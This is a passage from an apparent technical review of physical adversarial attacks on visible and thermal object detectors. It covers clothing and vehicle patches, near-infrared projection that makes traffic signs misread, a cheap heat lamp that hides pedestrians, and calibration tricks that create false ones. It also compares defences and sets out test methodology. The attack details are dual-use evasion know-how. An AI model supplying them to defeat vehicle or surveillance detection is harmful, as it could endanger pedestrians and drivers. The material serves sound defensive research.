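| Prob-L, late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 | 79.2 | 99.8 |
| YOLOv11, visible only | 9.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 61.2 | 98.8 |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 64.4 | 99.4 |

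The random clothing makes this trial convincing. It changed the miss rate by less than 2 percentage points compared with ordinary clothing, so colourful print and shiny film alone are not enough to hide a person. The arrangement of print and film raised the miss rate by a further 52 to 64 points, depending on the detector.

The comparison with the unified patch is less fair. Volunteers held the patch, which was designed for a limited range of angles, while the camera filmed from every direction. The results therefore show that a small flat patch gives poor all-round protection, but not how well it works from the front.

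NORP's average success rate fell from 99.6% in software to 71.0% on camera. The simulation couldn't include every fold in the fabric, and the film may have reflected warmer or colder surroundings than the model assumed. The detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothing on camera than in software. The 5,220 image pairs show only five volunteers and come from videos averaging 45 frames, so many of the pairs must be similar.

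### Patches for vehicles

Long et al. and Huang et al. both ran their software tests on DroneVehicle and VisDrone, which contain aerial images, and LLVIP, which contains street scenes in low light. The patches covered up to 30% of each target. The table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN.

| Patch | DroneVehicle | VisDrone | LLVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
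| Random | 2.4–11.2 | 5.6–13.7 | 9.3–16.5 |
| Unified patch | 33.7–46.9 | 37.5–49.2 | 40.3–52.0 |
| CDUPatch | 57.5–70.4 | 60.3–71.8 | 63.0–73.2 |
| MEC-Patch | 64.1–81.7 | 69.8–77.2 | 77.1–86.1 |

MEC-Patch has the highest rates, but its lead over CDUPatch is uncertain. For the other three rows, the MEC-Patch paper gives the same figures as the CDUPatch paper, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them instead of testing those patches on their own trained detectors. The CDUPatch result on LLVIP is unrealistic because the software pasted in a thermal pattern that forms only in sunlight, while most of the scenes are dark.

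Long and colleagues added a fourth dataset, MSDrone, with more than 2,000 image pairs of vehicles at varied distances and angles. CDUPatch's success rates on MSDrone ranged from 65.2% to 74.6%. Adding MSDrone to the training images and cropping vehicles at several scales made the patch more effective.

In the physical tests, the researchers put printed boards on car roofs and filmed them with drones carrying both visible and infrared cameras. They report that three patches worked from all sides and at distances from 10 or 20 metres up to 90 or 100 metres, as long as the car was turned no more than 50 or 60 degrees relative to the camera. They don't give success rates or numbers of frames for these ranges, so it is unclear how reliably a patch had to work for a distance to count.

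Long and colleagues also compared the optimised patch with plain boards in five colours, in what they describe as a real-world test. The plain boards had success rates of 2.9% to 5.5% in visible light and 4.6% to 10.9% in infrared, compared with 71.5% and 75.6% for the optimised patch. This suggests the pattern matters much more than the area covered. But none of the plain boards was black, the colour that should get hottest in the sun. The optimised patch's two figures also appear in the software results for YOLOv5 on MSDrone, so they may not come from filmed cars.

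Huang and colleagues tested MEC-Patch only in software, using the datasets and simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night. In the simulated scenes, the patch succeeded 53.5% to 59.0% of the time across five detectors, including YOLOv11, while random patches succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. The simulation used the same emission-only formula as the patch design, so it could not test whether reflected radiation would weaken the pattern outdoors.

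### Fooling two detectors or one fused detector

A system with a visible and an infrared camera can run a separate detector on each image and raise an alarm if either detects an object. An attacker then has to fool both detectors in the same frame. A fused detector combines the bands and gives one answer, so the attacker only has to change that answer. The attacks in the studies differ in which of these two designs they target.

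| Attack | Target | Tested on camera |
|---|---|---|
| Unified patch | Separate detectors originally, fused ones too in the NORP trial | yes |
| Film over print | One detector with middle fusion | yes |
| NORP | Early, middle and late fusion, and a separate pair | yes |
| CDUPatch | Apparently separate detectors | yes |
| MEC-Patch | Unclear, but the search scores each band separately | no |

When separate detectors handle the visible and infrared images, the most useful figure is the share of objects that both miss, which the CDUPatch paper doesn't report. On MSDrone, YOLOv5 missed 69.2% of vehicles in visible images and 73.8% in infrared. The paper's overall success rate of 71.5% is exactly the average of these two rates, and the overall rate for YOLOv8 also equals the average for its two bands. Both detectors could have missed from 43.0% of the vehicles, if their misses overlapped as little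 as possible, to 69.2%, if they overlapped as much as possible. If the misses were independent, the share would be 51%.

The same calculation applies to the YOLOv11 pair in the NORP trial. With miss rates of 61.2% and 64.4%, the share of people missed by both detectors was between 25.6% and 61.2%. An alarm triggered by either detector would therefore have found between 39% and 74% of the people. The second sensor may have helped a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often the detectors failed together. Such an alarm would also include the false alarms of both detectors, which none of these trials measured.

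Fusion can remove some of the protection that a thermal detector provides against visible-band attacks. One late-fusion rule treats the detectors' scores as independent evidence and multiplies their odds. Suppose the thermal detector gives a person a score of 0.7 (odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33) and the attacked visible detector gives 0.2 (odds of 0.25). The product is 0.58, or a fused score of 0.37. At a threshold of 0.6, the thermal detector alone would have detected the person, but the fused detector misses them.

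In the NORP trial, all three fused detectors missed more people than either single-band detector. Fusion may not be the cause, because the single-band detectors used YOLOv11, a newer design that also missed fewer people in ordinary clothing. A fairer test would run the same detector design on each band alone and on both together.

A pattern that fools a fused detector may not fool a pair of separate detectors, one for each band. In software tests, a clothing pattern that Zhu and colleagues optimised for Prob-E fooled Prob-M 99.0% of the time, but fooled Prob-L only 11.2% of the time and the YOLOv11 pair 1.0%. The figure for the pair appears to count only people whom both detectors missed, since the pattern optimised for the pair scored 98.4%, slightly below its rate against either detector alone. If so, at least one detector in the pair almost always found the person wearing the Prob-E pattern.

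This protection worked only when the attacker had prepared for the wrong system. Against a separate pair of Deformable DETR detectors, the Prob-E pattern succeeded 48.6% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues optimised one pattern for all four kinds of system, it succeeded at least 96.2% of the time against each, and 76.4% to 99.0% of the time against four other systems that they had not used in the optimisation.

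A second sensor therefore helps most against an attacker who has prepared for only one. It can also help when the weather or the time of day defeats half of a two-band attack. For example, CDUPatch's thermal pattern should fade after dark, so a thermal camera could still detect the car when the colour camera picks up little. NORP doesn't have this weakness, because aluminium film keeps its contrast at night as long as the wearer is warmer than the surroundings. NORP's physical results average over all times of day, so they don't show how much its success rate changes between day and night.

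### Near-infrared light and ordinary cameras

An attacker can also use infrared light against a camera intended for visible light. The silicon sensors in ordinary cameras respond to near infrared. Most consumer cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some vehicle cameras lack one because it would reduce their performance in the dark. Without the filter, near-infrared light changes the colours in the camera's image, but a person looking at the same object can't see the light.

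Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns of near-infrared light onto traffic signs. They model the effect on each colour channel c as

new value = V_c + ρ_c · V_red

where V_c is the channel's value in ordinary light and V_red is the value of the red channel. The factor ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. If V_red is 100, for example, a factor of 0.5 raises it to 150, but a factor of 0.05 raises it only to 105. The attack chooses which parts of the sign the infrared light reaches, using a random search that needs the classifier's output scores but not its gradients.

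Bright surroundings limit the attack. In software, it made a classifier misread other German speed-limit signs as the lowest limit 96.1% of the time at 10 lux, which is close to darkness, and 92.5% at 2,000 lux. The rate fell to 41.1% at 4,000 lux and 4.7% at 5,000 lux, which is still much dimmer than direct sunlight, usually tens of thousands of lux.

The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux and covered five goals: lowering a speed limit, raising one, turning a stop sign into a speed limit, causing any misreading, and hiding a sign from a detector. Zimmer and colleagues tried ten patterns for each goal. At the standard camera position, all the patterns worked indoors, and 80% to 100% worked outdoors. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The classifier still read the signs correctly under infrared light without a pattern, so the added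 light alone did not cause the errors.

In further tests filmed from a car approaching the signs from 30 metres away, the attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h, depending on the attack's goal. Safety concerns ruled out tests at higher speeds. Nine of ten patterns also caused misreadings with a second camera that had a different sensor.

All these results come from research models, not commercial vehicle software. Zimmer and colleagues reported the weakness to several car and camera manufacturers and proposed a way to detect the patterns. Adding a thermal camera would help little against this attack, because the print on a traffic sign normally has almost no contrast in a thermal image.

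## Practical difficulties of physical patch tests

The result of a physical patch test depends on the patch, the material, the weather, the camera and the software that turns sensor readings into an image. A fault in any of these can make a good patch fail or a useless one appear to work. For example, AdvIG's two-line pattern lost 32 percentage points between software and camera, and nothing in the trial showed where the loss occurred. Most thermal cameras also rescale each frame to suit its contents, so a patch can change parts of the image that it doesn't cover.

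### From the design to the surface

A patch design reproduced with temperature or emissivity doesn't keep a constant grey value. If a cold pack starts 10 K colder than the clothing around it and the difference halves every 20 minutes, only 2.5 K remains after 40 minutes. If the tester films at 4 metres first and at 8 metres last, the attack will seem to weaken with distance even if distance has no effect.

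Aluminium stickers keep their emissivity, but the radiation they reflect changes with the sky. For a sticker with an emissivity of 0.1 on a car at 300 K, the grey-body formula gives an apparent temperature of about 287 K under cloud that radiates like a surface at 285 K. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K, it gives about 256 K. The sticker therefore looks about 30 degrees colder when the cloud clears, and tilting it towards a warm building would undo much of the change. Sun and wind also alter the car's temperature.

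### Distance, lens and noise

The number of pixels across a flat patch that faces the camera is roughly

pixels = N · w / (2 · d · tan(φ/2))

where N is the number of pixels across the image, w is the patch's width, d is its distance and φ is the camera's field of view. With 640 pixels across 40 degrees, a patch 30 centimetres wide spans about 26 pixels at 10 metres and about 5 at 50 metres. In a square of 5 by 5 pixels, 16 of the 25 lie on the border, where the lens blurs the patch into its background. Small cameras reach this limit much sooner. The Lepton, a thermal module that FLIR makes for mobile devices, has 80 pixels across 50 degrees, so the same patch would span fewer than 3 pixels at 10 metres.

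Sensor noise matters most in scenes with little thermal contrast. Tiliwalidi and colleagues used a camera with a rated noise below 0.07 K. If 255 grey levels span 30 K, noise of 0.07 K is about 0.6 of a level. If the same levels span only 1.3 K, it is about 14 levels, which is more than a gradient attack is usually allowed to change each pixel.

### Automatic gain control

Automatic gain control (AGC) sets how a thermal camera converts raw readings into grey levels in each frame. *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) describes a simple version, which subtracts the frame's lowest reading and divides by its range:

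grey level = 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Suppose a thermal camera maps the temperature range of each scene linearly to levels 0–255. In a scene that runs from 280 to 310 K, a person at 300 K appears at level 170 and the wall behind them, at 295 K, appears at level 127.5, a contrast of 42.5 levels. A patch with an apparent temperature of 270 K widens the range to 40 K. This raises the person to about level 191 and the wall to about 159, and reduces the contrast to 31.9 levels. The patch has removed a quarter of the contrast without covering the person or the wall.

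A physical patch can change the camera's gain, unlike one that software pastes into a finished image. A plain patch at 270 K would change the gain in the same way as an optimised one, so a control patch needs the same apparent temperature and size as the optimised patch.

Many cameras use more complex conversions. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared datasets and found that histogram equalisation was the most common method. It gives more grey levels to temperatures that many pixels share. FLIR's *Basic AGC for Radiometric Lepton images* recommends it for scenes with very hot objects, which linear scaling handles badly. Under full histogram equalisation, the area of a patch limits its effect on other pixels. A patch that covers 5% of the image can shift the rest by at most about 13 grey levels, however cold it is.

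### A heat lamp that hides a pedestrian

An attacker can exploit the camera's processing without designing a patch. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three thermal cameras with a $20 ceramic lamp made for reptile tanks. The lamp reaches 240 °C but gives off no visible light.

The lamp reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91% when it was 2 metres from an InfiRay T2S camera and by 50% at 20 metres. The pedestrian's position did not affect the loss, as the scaling formula predicts. In a scene that runs from 20 to 35 °C, the formula gives a person at 33 °C a brightness level of 221 out of 255. Adding a lamp at 240 °C lowers that to 15, a fall of 93%.

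Plateau equalisation, a form of histogram equalisation common in car cameras, is supposed to preserve contrast. It caps the count for each brightness value so that a large, uniform background can't take most of the grey levels. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that scaling becomes linear when no count reaches the cap. This explanation is doubtful, because the standard algorithm then becomes ordinary histogram equalisation, but their measurements of lost brightness don't depend on it. In three thermal datasets, 19% to 61% of images stayed below a cap of 2,500.

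In a road test, a car drove at 40 km/h towards a person standing beside the lamp. The table shows how often three detectors missed the person.

| Camera | YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | 100% |
| InfiRay T2S | 100% | 93% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | 43–78% |

The paper gives only one range for the XK-C130, covering all three detectors. In an earlier night-time trial, the detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp, so the lamp clearly had an effect. But the researchers set the Boson's cap high enough to trigger the weakness in that trial, so the results show what can happen at that setting but not how often it would happen in normal use.

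A colour camera did not always compensate for the lamp's effect on thermal images. When the researchers added this effect to stored thermal images and left the colour images unchanged, an early-fusion Faster R-CNN lost 0.80 of its pedestrian mAP, which had been at least 0.94. DAMSDet, which merges features from the two bands, lost 0.31.

### Calibration that leaves a shape behind

The zero point of each pixel in a thermal camera drifts as the camera warms or cools, so the camera has to correct it every few minutes. Some cameras briefly close a shutter to do this. Others estimate the correction from the scene itself, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues modelled their method as a moving average:

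new estimate = ω · (current reading) + (1 − ω) · (old estimate)

For the T2S, ω is about 0.2. If a hot object adds 100 units to a pixel's reading, the estimate rises by 20 after one update, 36 after two and 67 after five. After the object leaves, the camera subtracts too much until the next calibration, leaving a dark shape in the image.

The researchers used aluminium foil to give the lamp a human outline and exposed the cameras to it before calibration. As the car then drove 500 metres at 40 km/h, the detectors reported a false pedestrian at least 91.8% of the time with the T2S, 83.6% with the XK-C130 and 55.1% with the Boson. The lamp had to be close to the camera. In the outdoor set-up, it was 50 centimetres from the T2S and XK-C130 and 3 metres from the Boson.

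Reflections inside the lens can also produce false objects. A hot object at image position (x_s, y_s) creates a faint, inverted copy at (2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s), where (x_o, y_o) is the optical centre. In an image of 640 by 512 pixels, a lamp at (200, 150) would produce a copy at about (440, 362).

Ordinary wearable patches are probably too cool to leave calibration marks, since a source had to be at least 60 °C at 50 centimetres to leave one on the T2S. But a car exhaust or direct sun could leave a mark, which might still be there when the tester films the next patch.

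The researchers also changed the processing to ignore sharp spikes in the histogram, which raised detection of a person beside the lamp to between 96.3% and 100%. They alerted some camera manufacturers but don't expect to learn whether the companies change their algorithms, according to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*.

### Recording, alignment and labels

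Recording can introduce further errors. Video compression discards fine detail and can smear a small patch into its surroundings. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* points out that export-restricted thermal cameras often run below 9 frames a second. Recording their output at 25 frames a second requires duplicating frames, so at least 16 of every 25 are copies that add no evidence.

Tests with two cameras also need aligned images. Suppose a colour and a thermal camera, each with 640 pixels across 40 degrees, sit 10 centimetres apart, with their images aligned for objects 50 metres away. For an object at 5 metres, the images are about 16 pixels out of line, or nearly a third of the width of a 30-centimetre patch. Timing adds to the error, because a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 17 centimetres between frames at 9 frames a second. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion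 for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) measures how sensitive its detector's input is to misalignment, and two-band patch studies could do the same.

Misalignment between the colour and thermal images can also corrupt the labels. If the tester draws a box 20 pixels wide on the colour image and copies it to the thermal image 7 pixels too far to one side, a perfect detection overlaps the label in only 13 of the 27 pixel columns the two boxes cover. The intersection over union is then 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the tester counts the detection as an error and wrongly attributes it to the patch.

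### How much evidence a video contains

A standard correction for the similarity of frames from the same video is

effective frames = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per video, and ρ is the correlation between results within a video. The NORP clothing trial had 5,220 frames from 116 videos, or 45 per video. If ρ is 0.5, which is an assumption, the divisor is 23 and the frames carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. For a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The true margin for each kind of clothing would be wider still, because several kinds shared these frames.

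Longer videos hardly help. With a correlation ρ of 0.5 between frames of the same video, 116 videos provide no more information than 232 independent frames, however long they run, so filming more videos is much more useful.

The problem is worse when each condition has only one clip. Wei and colleagues filmed 20-second clips of their insulating patches, in which the person stayed within 5 degrees of the same posture. With the same assumed correlation, the roughly 200 frames in each clip provide about as much information as two independent frames. A single clip also can't show how much the result would vary if the researchers set everything up again.

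### Printed patches filmed from a drone

The clearest published failure of a physical patch comes from a test with visible-light cameras. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patches in a Californian desert. They put patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground, and recorded 22 videos from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They then analysed the footage with four versions of Faster R-CNN.

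The patches had worked well in software. For a model trained on drone photographs of a military vehicle, the larger patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, while an untrained patch of the same size had no effect. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found most of the vehicles, and its mAP fell mainly because of false detections. For a model trained on aerial images of cars, the larger patch reduced mAP from 0.45 to zero, but an untrained one reduced it to 0.27, so 40% of the loss came from covering part of the image.

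Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in their outdoor tests in which a patch worked as intended. They then checked whether the printing was at fault. Close-up phone photographs of the patches produced false detections, and so did a patch pasted into the desert images by software. This suggests that scale, lighting or both caused the failure.

Scale is the more likely cause. In the satellite images used to design one patch, each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide represented an object 48 metres across. The printed version was about one-fortieth of that width. If the drone's camera had a 70-degree field of view, the print would have spanned about 14 pixels from 400 feet. In a software example, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size completely removed the patch's effect.

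However, most of these patches were poorly prepared for outdoor use. The researchers applied expectation over transformation to only one of the eight, using random changes of size, and it did no better than the others. They tried one attack method, trained each model for at most eight hours and judged some results by eye. The trial shows that a patch can work in software and fail completely outdoors, but it is weak evidence about patches designed for the drone's filming distances.

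*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, gives a less negative account of what appears to be the same trial. It reports that below about 100 feet (30 metres), patches stopped the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly, and in its examples the detectors split the vehicle into two objects. The accounts may differ because they define success differently, since a detector that reports two objects has made an error but hasn't missed the vehicle.

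The RAND study treats physical delivery as a major obstacle for an attacker. In a software test on small colour photographs, limiting the attacker's knowledge gave little protection. Attacks reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when the attacker had to guess its design and training data. But the researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant aircraft might require a patch the size of a football field. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to military systems than academic research implies, partly because ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and more effective.

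They also estimate that if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. They note that this assumes uncorrelated errors. If the correct frames came in runs of 30, the detector would find the vehicle only about once every 100 seconds.

Both studies concern earlier models. The researchers adapted Faster R-CNN to aerial images with limited data, so newer detectors could be more or less vulnerable. Neither study tested a thermal camera.

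### A protocol for a small vehicle

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) designed a more systematic test in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They used a printed stop sign and the QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle with a visible-light camera. They trained the detector on traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from the same camera and added the camera's lens distortion, so the training and test images matched more closely than in the desert trial.

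The study compared plain white and black squares with three adversarial patterns that an image generator had made to look like natural pictures. Each patch was tested in three sizes, at three places on the sign and at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres, for a total of 225 arrangements. In each arrangement, the car and sign stayed still for 15 seconds while YOLOv5n, a small detector running on the vehicle, recorded its confidence score for the stop sign. The table shows how much each patch changed the average confidence.

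| Patch size and distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Three adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.779 | +0.022 | +0.001 | −0.128 to −0.223 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.779 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.323 to −0.359 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.786 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.041 to −0.106 |
| Large, 0.90 m | 0.899 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.004 to −0.013 |

The small patches give the clearest evidence that the pattern matters, because plain squares of that size had almost no effect at 0.30 metres. The large patterns caused a bigger fall, but a plain white square caused one at least three quarters as large. At 0.60 metres, the black square caused a bigger fall than any of the patterns.

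Even the strongest result doesn't show that the car would have missed the sign. Subtracting the largest drop, 0.359, from the average confidence of 0.779 leaves 0.42, well above the default YOLOv5 threshold of 0.25 that Bhupathiraju and colleagues used. The confidence without a patch also varied, from 0.711 at 0.38 metres to 0.851 at 0.45 metres. This 0.14 difference is larger than nearly all the patch effects at 0.45 metres or more. Repeating each arrangement on different days would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

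The same design would work for a thermal camera if the tester also controlled temperature and gain. The plain squares would need to match the adversarial patch's apparent temperature, and the tester would need to record when the camera calibrated.

### What a test report should state

A report on a thermal patch test should come with the raw recordings, because nobody can reconstruct them from the processed video. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) notes that most image enhancement is irreversible. With the raw frames, other researchers can repeat the conversion to video at different gain settings and see whether the attack still works. They also need the processed frames, which show what the detector received.

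A fixed conversion would remove the gain problem, but it needs a suitable scale. *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017) suggests centring the scale on the median reading and multiplying raw levels by a constant, such as 0.5. Its camera records in steps of 0.01 °C, so with that constant the 256 grey levels would cover only about 5 °C. A constant of 0.1 would cover about 26 °C, which is better suited to a scene with people in it.

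The report should also list the settings that affect the image:

- the gain method and its limits
- the lens and field of view
- the true frame rate and the compression
- the times of calibration, which some cameras reveal with an audible click

Testers should also report the temperatures of the patch, the clothing or bodywork around it, the air, and the surroundings that the patch reflects, ideally measured at the start and end of every take. Readers can then tell whether a patch failed because its design was bad or because it was at the wrong temperature.

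Each session should test the optimised patch, a control patch of the same size and material, and no patch, in random order. If the optimised patch always came last, a wall or cold pack that warmed during the session could account for any difference in results.

Confidence intervals should treat sessions, not frames, as the independent units. Suppose a patch succeeds in 95%, 90%, 100%, 60%, 85% and 70% of frames in six sessions of 200 frames each, an average of 83%. Treating all 1,200 frames as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, while an interval based on the six session results gives about 16. The wider interval is a better guide to a seventh session, though it applies only to the people, places and weather in the trial.

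A report should give the result for every condition, including failures. In *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024), the average success rate was 91.86%, and 34 of the 72 combinations of distance and angle reached 100%. The worst combination reached 49.26%, which matters to an attacker who can't choose the camera's position. Publishing the detector's confidence for each frame would also let readers apply their own threshold instead of a fixed one, such as the 0.5 in *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023).

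## Tests of defences against patches

Training a detector on images that contain patches makes attacks with patches added in software much less successful, and can do so without lowering accuracy on clean images. It is less certain how well these defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Few studies test this in infrared, and those that used real infrared recordings do not report any attacks redesigned to get round the defence.

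Researchers have tried three defences against patches. One is to train the detector on images containing patches, so that it learns to recognise partly covered people. Another is to find the patch, replace it with plausible image content and pass the repaired image to an unchanged detector. The third is to use agreement checks, which compare detections from different sensors or successive frames and treat a mismatch as a warning.

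### Training on random patches

A patch that works through an infrared camera usually has a coarse shape and only one or two grey levels. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, therefore tried preparing a detector with random patches instead of computed ones. In their method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), a program adds square patches of random size, angle and position to each training image. It makes each patch black, fills it with random noise or inverts the grey values of the pixels underneath. The detector, YOLOv5, also learns to report patches as a second type of object, using the loss

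0.9 · L_person + 0.1 · L_patch

The weights make finding people the priority. Training takes no longer than usual, because the program doesn't have to compute any attacks.

The main test used 84 thermal images containing 154 people. AdvPatch is a pattern designed for colour cameras, and its detail is too fine to make from warm and cold materials. The hot and cold patches come from *HOTCOLD Block*. The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five training runs.

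| Training | No patch | Random noise patch | AdvPatch | Hot and cold patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.920 | 0.644 | 0.207 | 0.362 |
| Random patches, no patch label | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.509 | 0.658 |
| POD | 0.936 | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.764 |
| Computed patches, no patch label | 0.926 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.788 |

POD recovered most of the precision lost to two attacks that its training had not included. Labelling the patches greatly improved the score against AdvPatch but slightly lowered it under random noise. Training on patches computed with the AdvPatch method itself worked a little better than POD but took five times as long.

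With POD, the hot and cold patches did only slightly more damage than random noise. Strack and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors came from the patches covering people. POD also worked against insulating patches with a separate shape and position for each image, raising average precision from 0.501 to 0.913 on 97 images from another dataset.

POD did not measurably reduce clean accuracy. The clean score rose from 0.920 to 0.936 on one dataset, a small gain for a test set of 154 people, and stayed at about 0.98 on the other. However, these scores measure only how well the detector finds people, not how often it mistakes a bag or a reflective jacket for a patch, which would matter if patch detections triggered an alarm.

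All the patches were digital, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers recomputed the attacks against the POD-trained detector.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An attack that ignores the defence looks for the patch

p₁ = argmax over p of E[ L( f( A(x, p) ) ) ]

where A pastes patch p into image x, f is the undefended detector, L is its loss and E is the average over images. The tester then tries p₁ on the defended detector, g. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it directly:

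p₂ = argmax over p of E[ L( g( A(x, p) ) ) ]

A defence may only move a detector's weak points, so that the original patch fails but a new patch, optimised against the defended detector, works as well as the original did before the defence was added. Testing only the original patch would make such a defence look successful.

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two defences against UPPA, a single pattern of curved cold patches meant to hide any pedestrian. They retrained YOLOv3 on five UPPA images for every clean one, and separately tested a watermark-based defence that fills in the patched area (inpainting). Both tests used stored images from MFNet's street-scene dataset.

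| Defence | Patch optimised again against the defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.21% |
| Training on UPPA patches | no | 28.16% |
| Training on UPPA patches | yes | 36.89% |
| Watermark-based inpainting | not stated | 66.09% |

The adaptive attack regained only about 15% of what the training had taken away, so the training seems to have removed much of the weakness instead of moving it. But the attacker's search used no gradients and was limited to 50 candidates and 10 rounds. On another dataset, this search succeeded 62.42% of the time, not far ahead of purely random search at 55.41%. A finer grid and a wider pattern raised the success rate to 78.34%, but the adaptive test doesn't appear to have allowed a larger pattern. A stronger attacker might therefore do considerably better than 36.89%.

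The increase from 28.16% to 36.89% is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the counts, but the percentages fit 29 and 38 misses out of 103 people, which would make the difference only nine people.

It also doesn't report the detector's clean accuracy after training. A drop in clean accuracy can distort the attack's success rate, which includes only people the detector found before the attack. Suppose an ordinary detector finds 90 people and the attack hides 60, a success rate of 67%. If a retrained detector finds only 50 and the attack hides 20, the rate falls to 40%, but the detector still finds just 30 people under attack. Only a clean accuracy figure could settle whether this happened here, but the percentages in the table suggest that it did not. The 86.21% before training fits 75 misses out of 87 people, while the rate after training implies a total of 103.

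Training and testing on the same kind of patch may overstate the protection. Unlike Strack and colleagues, Hu and colleagues did not test whether the retrained detector resisted other patches. They also did not test either defence in physical trials, where UPPA's success rate without a defence was 92.59%.

That physical result also casts doubt on an argument for testing POD only in software, in which Strack and colleagues treat digital attacks as an upper limit on what a physical attack can do. UPPA succeeded more often in the physical test than on either the MFNet images or the images used to design it. The people and distances differed, so this doesn't prove that the physical patch was stronger, but we can't safely assume that a digital test shows the worst a physical attack can do.

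### Finding and repairing the patch

An inpainting defence has to find the patch and restore what it covers. The watermark-based test on UPPA used "non-blind" inpainting, which usually means the program is told which pixels to replace. If so, the attack's high remaining success rate reflects poor restoration. Hu and colleagues suggest that UPPA's smooth shapes overlap the person so closely that filling them in can damage the heat pattern the detector needs.

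A more capable repair method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Adding noise to the whole attacked image and then removing it works poorly against patches, because enough noise to destroy the patch also destroys the scene. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a moderate amount of noise can reveal where the patch is, because denoised versions of the image differ most there.

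Their defence, DIFFender, adds noise and then denoises the image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. It repeats this three times and marks the pixels where the two versions differ most:

mask = 1 where (1/3) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| > θ, and 0 elsewhere

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two denoised versions in round i, and θ is a threshold. The program slightly enlarges the marked area, and the diffusion model fills it with new content, guided by a prompt such as "clean". Wei and colleagues tuned the prompts on eight attacked images.

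The original version damaged infrared images so badly that YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of the people in processed images that had no patches. The researchers therefore used ten infrared images to teach the model an extra prompt term for infrared, and tuned the prompts to preserve edges and uniform temperatures.

They tested the result on 128 images of people whom the detectors had originally found with high confidence. The table shows the percentage missed at a confidence threshold of 0.5, before and after adding DIFFender.

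| Detector | No patch | Insulating patch | Unified patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 84.4 → 14.8 | 89.1 → 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0 → 5.5 | 86.7 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 19.5 |

The five older image-processing defences were all much less effective. The best of them, total variation minimisation, which smooths an image while keeping its main edges, left attack success rates of 47.7% to 73.4%.

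DIFFender made YOLOv3 miss 9 of the 128 people even when the images had no patch. The repair may therefore account for a large part of the remaining misses under attack.

DIFFender also worked on recordings of a person wearing the unified patch. When the person faced the camera, it reduced the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 from 76.6% to 19.5%. At angles of up to 30 degrees, the patch worked less well without the defence, but DIFFender reduced its success rate only from 53.9% to 28.9%. The paper doesn't report how often the defended detector missed unpatched people in these recordings.

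Wei and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on visible-light images. DIFFender's threshold normally blocks gradient attacks because a tiny change to the patch usually leaves the mask unchanged. To get around this, they ran the real defence forwards but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. With DIFFender, one classifier still labelled 88.3% of images correctly under one such attack and 71.9% under another, compared with 0.4% and 15.2% with JPEG compression. These results are encouraging, but the infrared version needs its own adaptive test because it uses different prompts and has much less texture to work with.

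### Counting shapes on traffic signs

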